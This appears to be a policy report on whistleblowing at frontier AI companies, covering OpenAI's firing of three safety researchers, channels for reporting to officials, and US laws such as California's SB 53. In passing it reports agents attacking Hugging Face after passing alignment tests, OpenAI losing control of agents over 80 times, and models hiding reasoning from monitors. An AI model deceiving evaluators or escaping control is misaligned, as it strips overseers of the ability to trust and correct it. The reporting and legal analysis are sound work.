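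Both sides agree that she objected and that OpenAI then dismissed her. They disagree about the cause, and the public accounts don't include the evidence behind the discrimination complaint. It matters when the male employee complained, who investigated, and whether those people knew about her objections. OpenAI's case would be considerably stronger if the complaint predated the argument over adult mode, while evidence that managers sought a complaint afterwards would support hers. Sayidali and colleagues rightly worry that almost no one can prove retaliation in such a case, but an employer who dismissed someone for real misconduct would also struggle to convince the public without exposing the person who complained.

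### The three researchers fired in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which republishes a Wall Street Journal investigation.

All three had been pushing for more industry collaboration on safety. They were worried about new model designs that would be more capable but harder to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning in text called a chain of thought, which lets people look for signs of deception or dangerous plans. A model that did more of its thinking internally would leave less text to check. In August, Balesni and several colleagues wrote a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't see. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

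Korbak worked with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He argued internally that METR would not get enough access, while OpenAI's head of safety research wanted to keep outsiders from getting the company's intellectual property. Wang was mainly concerned that AI development was moving too fast.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to study the Hugging Face logs. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

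The researchers say that OpenAI gave them different reasons:

- Korbak says he was told that he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". He replies that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.
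- Wang says she was told that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake, through access she had asked OpenAI to remove nearly a year earlier, and reported it immediately.

All three deny ever giving confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October, in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what the researchers' open letter described, and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. They did not say what the information was. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for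 the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, which makes it harder to understand the reason Wang says she was given.

The podcaster Rob Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings were simultaneous. I don't put much weight on the timing, since a company that suspects several people of leaking has an obvious reason to confront them together. One investigation can also uncover different offences by different people. It is more damaging to OpenAI that it has accused three named people of a serious breach and withheld the details anyone would need to assess the accusation.

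It seems unlikely that OpenAI fired the three researchers simply for holding or publishing their opinions. They had criticised the company in public for weeks without losing their jobs. On 10 September Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. OpenAI's research leaders also say they agree with the letter that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry.

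Their contact with outsiders is much harder to separate from their safety work. Greenblatt was at the same time a collaborator on an official investigation, a campaigner for more transparent models and a suspected leaker. A message to him could have been both part of Korbak's job and a breach of OpenAI's rules. Balesni himself offered a fairly innocent explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as saying that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Nobody has publicly identified the source of the leak.

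The dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking up, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable. OpenAI's policy promises not to retaliate against people who report to outside authorities such as regulators and Congress. METR and Redwood Research, where Greenblatt then worked, are private nonprofits, so the promise would probably not cover a conversation with them, even when OpenAI has invited them in.

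Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has made a start by giving METR's staff "employee-like access" and telling its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model designs. That exception is a large one, because model design was what the OpenAI researchers were worried about. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Those contracts could specify which employees may talk to the assessors, through which apps, and what they must leave out.

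## How a concern reaches officials

OpenAI promises in its policy not to punish staff who report to outside authorities, but an employee still has to find an authority whose job covers her concern. The European Union's AI Office runs a reporting tool for insiders. In the United States, no federal agency licenses frontier models, so no federal official has the duty to read a tester's memo and decide whether training should stop. American insiders have mostly gone to officials with other responsibilities, who can act on only part of what an insider knows.

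Suppose a tester at OpenAI notices that a model could break out of its test environment. She tells her managers, who listen to her concern and decide to carry on.

### Recasting a safety concern for the securities regulator

The SEC exists to protect investors. It can demand documents, take a company to court and seek fines. It has no authority over the security of test environments, so the tester would have to turn her concern into a different complaint.

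She could tell the SEC that OpenAI misled investors. A company that sells shares, even privately, cannot legally deceive buyers about facts that matter to them. If OpenAI told investors that it tested models in secure isolation while its managers knew otherwise, the SEC might have a case. The danger to everyone else would hardly count, and a company that told investors its test environment was insecure would have little to fear. This route should become more useful if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, because a prospectus contains many more checkable statements about risk than companies make in a private funding round.

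She could instead say that OpenAI obstructed reports to the SEC. Rule 21F-17(a) forbids impeding anyone from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $18 million under this rule in January 2024. But such a complaint is about the contract, so the SEC could uphold it without learning anything about the model.

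The SEC is an awkward fit, but it offers unusually good confidentiality. It must protect information that could identify an insider, and she can stay anonymous even to its staff if a lawyer files for her. If her information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, she can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected.

### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In 2024, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the SEC alleging obstruction, and attached the company's agreements as exhibits. They followed it with a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. The SEC could evaluate the complaint by reading the contracts, without having to assess any AI risk.

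The letter said that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News. The outlet also lists possible breaches of the Defend Trade Secrets Act and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) adds that the agreements allegedly made staff waive their right to whistleblower compensation, which would remove the main financial reason to risk a career by reporting. OpenAI had promised in May to release many former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, so the whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the old agreements and to check the company's efforts to fix them.

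The complaint letter got a senator's attention within weeks, without anyone having to testify. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that Senator Grassley's office gave a copy to the Associated Press and said that legally protected whistleblowers had supplied it. The Washington Post reported the story first, and on 13 July the whistleblowers' law firm issued a press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The whistleblowers' names did not come out with it. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators.

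No public finding against OpenAI has followed. The SEC does not usually confirm or deny its investigations, so it may have closed the case, may still be working on it, or may never have opened one. Its recent AI cases concern other issues. It brought none in the first half of 2026, and the three it announced in August and September involved two bogus trading platforms and a start-up that allegedly exaggerated its prospects, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026).

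### The Senate hearing of September 2024

Legislators can hear a concern even when no law has been broken. The tester could give her memo to a senator's staff in private, or testify in public under her own name. A congressional committee can call witnesses, demand documents and propose new rules, but it cannot order OpenAI to fix the test environment. Any new rules may take years to pass.

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal heard from four people who had left AI companies: William Saunders, Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of AI*, 2024).

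Saunders had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff and resigned that February. In Saunders (2024), *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, he warned that companies were raising billions of dollars to build AGI, which he thought could arrive in as little as three years and cause catastrophic harm. His best first-hand evidence was about security. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) quotes him as saying that it "was not prioritized when I was at OpenAI". He said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he had complained to OpenAI's board about weak security too. Saunders wanted independent testing before and after release, and a safe way for staff to contact the government.

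Toner was one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, so she had unusual access and also a history with him. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, focused on the gap between insiders at the leading AI companies, who treated AGI as a serious goal they might reach soon, and the many outsiders who took such talk for marketing. She asked for transparency requirements, outside audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

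Mitchell had co-led Google's Ethical AI team until Google fired her in 2021, and was working at Hugging Face by the time of the hearing. She focused more on harms from existing systems, and wanted developers to analyse and document their training data and test how models perform for different groups. Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, thought voluntary self-regulation had failed. He told senators that many of the rules they needed were already in bills before them (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

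Because the witnesses disagreed about what to fear, their agreement about remedies was more useful. A senator who thought AGI was fantasy could still accept Mitchell's reasons for requiring documentation and outside tests. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone who attended, reports that the witnesses also agreed it was not too late to change the industry's direction. Luskin's *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) covers the discussion of legal protection for people like the witnesses.

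Congress was slow to use any of this. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards, but Congress has done little to follow up, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*. Hearings have continued, though some have limited formal power. In September 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal hosted one on surveillance AI, and the witnesses included Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta employee, according to News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*. She hosted it as co-chair of a caucus, which cannot issue subpoenas.

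### The New York City Council hearing of October 2026

On 5 October 2026, all 51 members of New York's city council met as a single committee for the first time since 2022, according to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026). They discussed human extinction and considered a package of AI bills from the council's speaker, Julie Menin. Jacob Coxon came voluntarily at her request. The council subpoenaed Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a researcher who had left Google DeepMind in June. A subpoena can help even willing witnesses, because a former employer would find it harder to punish them for evidence they were legally required to give.

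Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Besides making this forecast, he described his work at Anthropic, where he had spent the end of his time trying to "automate" himself. He said AI now writes most of the companies' code, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". The council could test this by asking the companies what share of code changes a person reviews, which they could presumably report.

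Kokotajlo said researchers were already poor at noticing misalignment and would soon get worse at it. He pointed out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had earned "reasonable-looking scores" on their alignment tests. This is a good example, but he had left OpenAI two years before the attack and was relying on what the company had disclosed.

Turner gave the most detailed inside account. He had opposed Google's deal with the Pentagon, which he said had "no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". He sent Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed the proposals to two senior policy executives, who Turner said had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. Turner named the people and the document, so Google could easily rebut him if he were wrong. A Google spokesperson declined to comment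 on the hearing, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it might subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit did not comply, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce its subpoena.

Menin asked the company witnesses to estimate the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of these was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). That seems a little unfair, since Dwyer added that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that humans can control them. But if even 1% is unacceptable, OpenAI needs a way to know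 that the risk is below 1%, and Dwyer had said she didn't know the figure.

The council also learned little about the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired four days earlier. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Dwyer said she had not been involved and did not know whether they had lost their jobs for sharing information. She said OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation.

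The bills before the council would give whistleblowers a share of fines, require outside approval for some AI systems used in the city, and create a "kill switch" for rogue ones. Coxon thought that a kill switch might help in the short term but that frontier development had to slow down. A city has little power to slow it, because developers can train models elsewhere.

### From a post or news report to an inquiry

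A concern reaches officials fastest when an insider makes it public. Coxon posted his resignation thread on 8 September 2026. Two days later, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess the company's models.

Scripps News wrote that the lawmakers appeared to be responding partly to Coxon. But both senators cited the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed in July. Coxon's post may explain why they acted that week, but it contained no new incident, so it gave them little to ask about. OpenAI replied that it had investigated the attack extensively and published a detailed report.

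Another senator said outright that she was using the post. Blackburn (2026) opened her column *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* with Coxon's warning and called for Congress to act. Most of the measures she recommended were her own existing proposals on children's safety, copyright and data centres, which have little to do with his fear of losing control of AI.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Hawley's subcommittee at its 30 September hearing that agents now work so fast, and in such volume, that detailed human supervision is often impossible and companies use AI to monitor AI (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). An outside evaluator like Painter can give Congress technical evidence without risking his job, but he sees only what the companies let him see.

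A news report with new facts can prompt more official action than a general warning. After the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, Representative Greg Casar said it looked as if the company was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand answers, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

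The letter also cited the New York Times report about ignored warnings, which it said came from two employees months before the attack on Hugging Face. The lawmakers were repeating the Times, so their letter does not corroborate its report. But they added that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar had not mentioned the warnings, a fact the newspaper could not easily have known. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that on the day of the new letter OpenAI said its improved monitors, in a replay, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That is encouraging, although an attack is easier to catch when the designers already know what it looked like.

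Casar's group could not compel a reply because individual members of Congress have no subpoena power. From January 2027, his party will control the committees that have this power.

Someone who speaks publicly loses most of the protection described so far. The SEC must protect a source's identity, while a newspaper source depends on the reporter's promise and on leaving no trace at work. Laws against retaliation usually don't cover public statements either. Someone who resigns first, as Coxon did, can't be fired but loses access to further evidence. Leaks are also an unreliable channel, because a company that investigates leakers aggressively will have fewer leaks.

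### What a subpoena can and cannot get

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had more power to demand information than Casar did. His office began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and sued the company on 16 November. The attack prompted the case, not an insider's report. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of an irreversible loss of control, but its claims rest on the company's conduct. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance.

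OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta says the company otherwise answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with his office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

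If Bonta's description is right, the tester could help most here. An official who doesn't know her memo exists can ask only for documents "relating to" the incident and then argue about what that phrase covers. She could give him the memo's date and its recipients' names.

The fines may be too small to worry OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 80 violations would come to $400,000 for the two named defendants. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

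### Lawyers and support groups

An insider who doesn't know which of these officials to approach should probably start with a lawyer. Conversations with a lawyer are privileged, and the lawyer can tell her what the law covers and file for her without giving her name. Whistleblower lawyers often work for a share of any award, so she may not have to pay in advance. But this arrangement favours cases likely to end in large fines. The lawyer would earn nothing from a report about a weak test environment that has misled no investor.

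Law firms also publicise their cases. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto named Sophie Luskin as the press contact for the OpenAI complaint, and she wrote the account of the Senate hearing for Whistleblower Network News. The site is useful for details of the complaint but is not an independent source on its merits.

Nonprofits can help people whose cases will never produce an award, because nonprofits are funded by donations. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential details, which suits someone who is unsure whether her concern is serious. The Signals Network helps whistleblowers get legal advice and psychological support and deal with the press.

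These groups have their own views, and donors may too. AIWI founder Karl Koch argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI's dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. The National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project have endorsed Grassley's whistleblower bill, according to Legal 500. Campaigning gives such groups contacts in Congress that a tester lacks, but she might reasonably prefer an adviser who isn't already publicly arguing with her employer.

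Safety research organisations are riskier to confide in because conversations with them are not legally privileged, and because such contacts were a factor in OpenAI's three dismissals in October.

None of the cases in the table has produced a public formal finding on an insider's safety concern. Hearings do not normally produce findings, and the California case is only weeks old. Confidential reports would not appear in the table, so an official may have received a warning and had the problem fixed, or taken no action, without the public knowing.

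| Route and recipient | Power | Confidentiality | Known AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities regulator (SEC) | Investigate, sue and seek fines over harm to investors or obstruction of reports | The SEC must protect the source's identity. The complaint itself can leak | OpenAI's agreements, 2024. No public finding |
| Congress | Committees can subpoena and propose laws. Individual members can only ask | Private briefings are possible. Testimony is usually public | Senate hearing, September 2024. House Democrats' letter, October 2026 |
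| City council (New York) | Subpoena witnesses and pass local laws | Public testimony | Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner, October 2026 |
| State attorney general (California) | Subpoena, sue, and seek penalties and court orders | Investigators can keep evidence private until they sue | Suit against OpenAI, November 2026, which the Hugging Face attack prompted. No ruling yet |
| Press or public post | None, but can prompt any of the above | A reporter's promise at most | Coxon's thread and the Times report on ignored warnings, September 2026 |
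| Lawyer or support group | None, but can choose a route and file a report | Legal privilege with a lawyer. Otherwise it depends on the group | Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, for the OpenAI whistleblowers |

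## What United States law protects now

A tester who takes her concern to an official may still lose her job for it. Most private employees in the United States, including most of OpenAI's staff, work at will, so their employer can dismiss them unless a contract or a statute forbids it. Whistleblower statutes forbid some dismissals, but Congress and the states wrote most of them for one industry or one kind of wrongdoing, so an AI insider needs one that covers her job, her warning and the person she told.

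### Federal exceptions

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. For staff of private companies, the most relevant federal statutes concern securities. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders or breaches of SEC rules, even if they only tell a manager. American staff at Google and Meta already have this protection, and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would gain it if their companies went public. Dodd-Frank offers better compensation, including double back pay, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower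 Protection Act*, an AI employee could use Dodd-Frank if, for example, a publicly traded company broke securities law in marketing its technology. Neither law protects employees who warn only that a model is dangerous.

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues write that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe. But the Act covers only government employees, so a federal scientist who tests a frontier model has more freedom to warn about it than the engineer who built it. Senator Grassley's pending bill would apply the same standard to AI companies.

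### General state laws

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report something they have reasonable cause to believe is illegal. The report can go to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies two gaps that matter for AI. The section doesn't cover contractors, whom frontier developers often hire to attack and evaluate models, and it doesn't protect reports of dangers that break no law.

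Section 740 of New York's Labor Law fills both gaps by covering contractors and protecting reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough. Someone who wants to report to a public body must usually try to tell a supervisor first, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger.

These statutes generally protect people who work in the state that passed them. A tester who works in San Francisco can't choose New York's law, even if it suits her better and her employer has an office in New York.

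### Who can use SB 53

California's SB 53 was an attempt to cover some of the dangers that section 1102.5 misses. Its special protection is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The copy of the statute published by AGORA defines such an incident as any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property.
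- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

LawAI thinks this definition could cover a large share of a company's staff or very few. On a broad reading, it arguably includes anyone who works on information security, because they address the risk of stolen model weights. On a narrow reading, only members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks would count. A court may eventually have to decide, but until then some employees will have to choose whether to speak without knowing if they are covered.

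Employees outside this group still benefit from SB 53, because it created new legal duties and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of them. For example, a large frontier developer must follow its own published safety framework and must not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If the company promises in its framework to isolate dangerous models during testing, an engineer who reasonably believes it is not doing so can report that as a violation of law. This may be the act's most useful effect for insiders, though it also gives companies a reason to write their frameworks vaguely.

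### The catastrophic-risk threshold

To be protected when nobody has broken a law, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

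To meet the definition, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

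The threshold depends on how large the harm could be, and the act does not specify how likely the harm must be. If a tester is certain that a model will cause $900 million of damage, with no serious injuries, that risk does not meet the threshold. But a 1% chance of $2 billion in damage may meet it if a court regards 1% as a material risk, although the expected damage is only $20 million. LawAI adds that a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate accidents without meeting the single-incident rule. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count either, however large it is.

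An employee needs reasonable cause for her belief about a risk, but she does not have to prove that a disaster would happen. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, therefore overstated the difficulty when she complained that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. Still, few testers can put a dollar figure on a new kind of failure, and a cautious one may say nothing because she can't tell whether her warning qualifies.

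Rosenberg was speaking to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet. Its article, *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, includes a table stating that SB 53 does not protect reports made before harm occurs. That is wrong for covered employees, who are protected when they report a foreseeable risk. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but that list determines which employees are covered, not what they may report.

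### Reporting under SB 53

SB 53's special protection covers reports made outside the company only if they go to California's attorney general or a federal authority. The act does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. The protection might therefore not cover an insider who sends her memo to a senator.

She can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. LawAI criticises the act for not requiring confidentiality when employees report outside the company. However, the hotline's own rules require officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill.

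The company must give anyone who reports through the anonymous internal channel a monthly update on the investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. OpenAI's published policy sets no deadline for answering safety concerns, so the monthly update is an improvement for the employees it covers. But the act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation.

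Under SB 53, an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the act if her employer identified and fired her. LawAI notes that the act does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify her. Identifying her may not be difficult if only a small safety team can use the channel.

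### Contracts, remedies and use so far

SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, so OpenAI's old exit agreements could not lawfully stop such an employee from going to the attorney general today. The act would not stop a company from banning public criticism. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, so an insider's protection could depend on the terms of a military contract they have never seen.

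San Francisco Public Press points out that the act does not mention companies taking back equity. A clause that cancelled someone's shares for contacting the attorney general would probably still be unlawful, since its purpose would be to prevent a protected report. It is less clear what a court would do about a company that quietly left a critic out of its next share sale.

Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing once a year. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticizes the act but welcomes this requirement.

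An employee who wins a retaliation case can get damages and her lawyer's fees. She can also ask for an injunction early in the case, which might get her job back during the dispute. The court must consider whether her treatment would discourage her colleagues from using their rights, and an appeal does not suspend the injunction. LawAI puts the state's penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, which a company with yearly revenue of $500 million takes in about every 11 minutes. The act's $1 million penalties are for breaches of its transparency rules.

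Legal protection for insiders does not guarantee that anyone will act on their reports. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a reported danger does not violate any law.

The public has no official count of how often insiders have used SB 53. The attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregate information about covered employees' reports every year, beginning on 1 January 2027. Until then the reports can remain entirely confidential, because the act exempts them from California's public records law. The yearly figures will cover only reports that the attorney general has reviewed, so they will exclude concerns that employees raised with their managers or a federal agency. A retaliation lawsuit would normally become public sooner.

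### How the bill became narrower

California state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried to regulate frontier models the year before with *SB 1047*. According to its official summary, that bill would have protected employees who reported an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Its ban on retaliation would also have applied to a developer's contractors and subcontractors. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

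San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts of SB 53 were also broad, covering any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, and that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 restricted protection to employees in safety roles. The Assembly committee's analysis of 11 September lists the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The state's expert working group had recommended covering contractors and third parties three months earlier.

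Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that if too many people were protected, more of them might use the law unfairly against companies, and that Encode took developers' worries about trade secrets seriously. The trade-secret argument is fairly weak, because the act protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, not to newspapers. The concern about protecting too many people is stronger, since companies must pay to defend against even mistaken claims, but it doesn't explain why a contractor should have less protection than an employee who runs the same tests.

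Wiener said he could not recall many details of the final changes. His communications director said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Wiener called it a "very bold new step" to protect reports about practices that may be legal. The reporters answered that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways had protected such reports for years, and covered contractors too.

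### Newer laws in New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower section, according to the list of contents in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an amendment removed the one in the original bill. The removal matters less than it might seem because section 740 already protects more people in New York, and at a lower threshold of harm, than SB 53's special protection does in California.

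Illinois modeled its law on California's SB 53. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's definition of a covered employee and its catastrophic-risk threshold, and adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients. Both laws include an anonymous internal channel with the same monthly and quarterly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the channel as an advance on California.

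SB 315 is weaker than SB 53 in court. It sets no special burden of proof and states that it creates no private right to sue. An employee would have to rely on Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 also amends, as McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* notes. Since 2025 that act has covered substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety as well as violations of law, so it may be more useful to an AI employee than SB 315.

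The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), in force since 1 October 2026, forbids frontier developers to adopt or enforce a "rule, regulation, policy or contract" that permits retaliation. A company that had no such rule but fired a tester might argue that it had not broken this part of the act. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, through court orders and penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) notes that the act's definition of catastrophic risk, unlike California's, leaves out a model that evades control. An autonomous cyberattack can still qualify if the possible harm is large enough.

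### How an employee proves retaliation

A dismissed employee usually has to prove that she made a protected report, that her employer knew it was hers, and that it helped cause the dismissal. If she successfully hid her identity, she may struggle to prove that her employer knew. A signed email to a manager exposes her to retaliation but gives her much better evidence.

The outcome of a retaliation case often depends on how large a role the employee's report must have played in her dismissal and who has to prove it. Under SB 53, she must show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor". The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

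Suppose a manager fires a tester partly because her warning annoyed him and partly because she missed deadlines. She only has to prove that the warning played some part in the decision. The company then has to show that it would have fired her for the missed deadlines alone, perhaps by pointing to colleagues it dismissed for missing as many. Under a stricter test, she would have to prove that she would have kept her job if she had never given the warning, and she would lose if the evidence on that point were evenly balanced.

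| Law | What the employee must show about the cause | What the employer must show in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | The report was a contributing factor. She need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway |
| Dodd-Frank | The employer acted because of her report | The statute sets no special burden |
| Federal Whistleblower Protection Act | The report was a contributing factor. The official's knowledge and the timing can be enough | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway |
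| California section 1102.5 and SB 53 | The report was a contributing factor | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway |
| New York section 740 | The employer acted because of her report | It has a defence if it acted on other grounds |

The employer bears the heavier burden only if the report was protected. A company facing a claim under SB 53 may therefore prefer to argue that the tester was not a covered employee, or that the danger she described was not catastrophic. If it wins either argument, it does not have to explain the dismissal under SB 53.

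### A dismissed tester under each law

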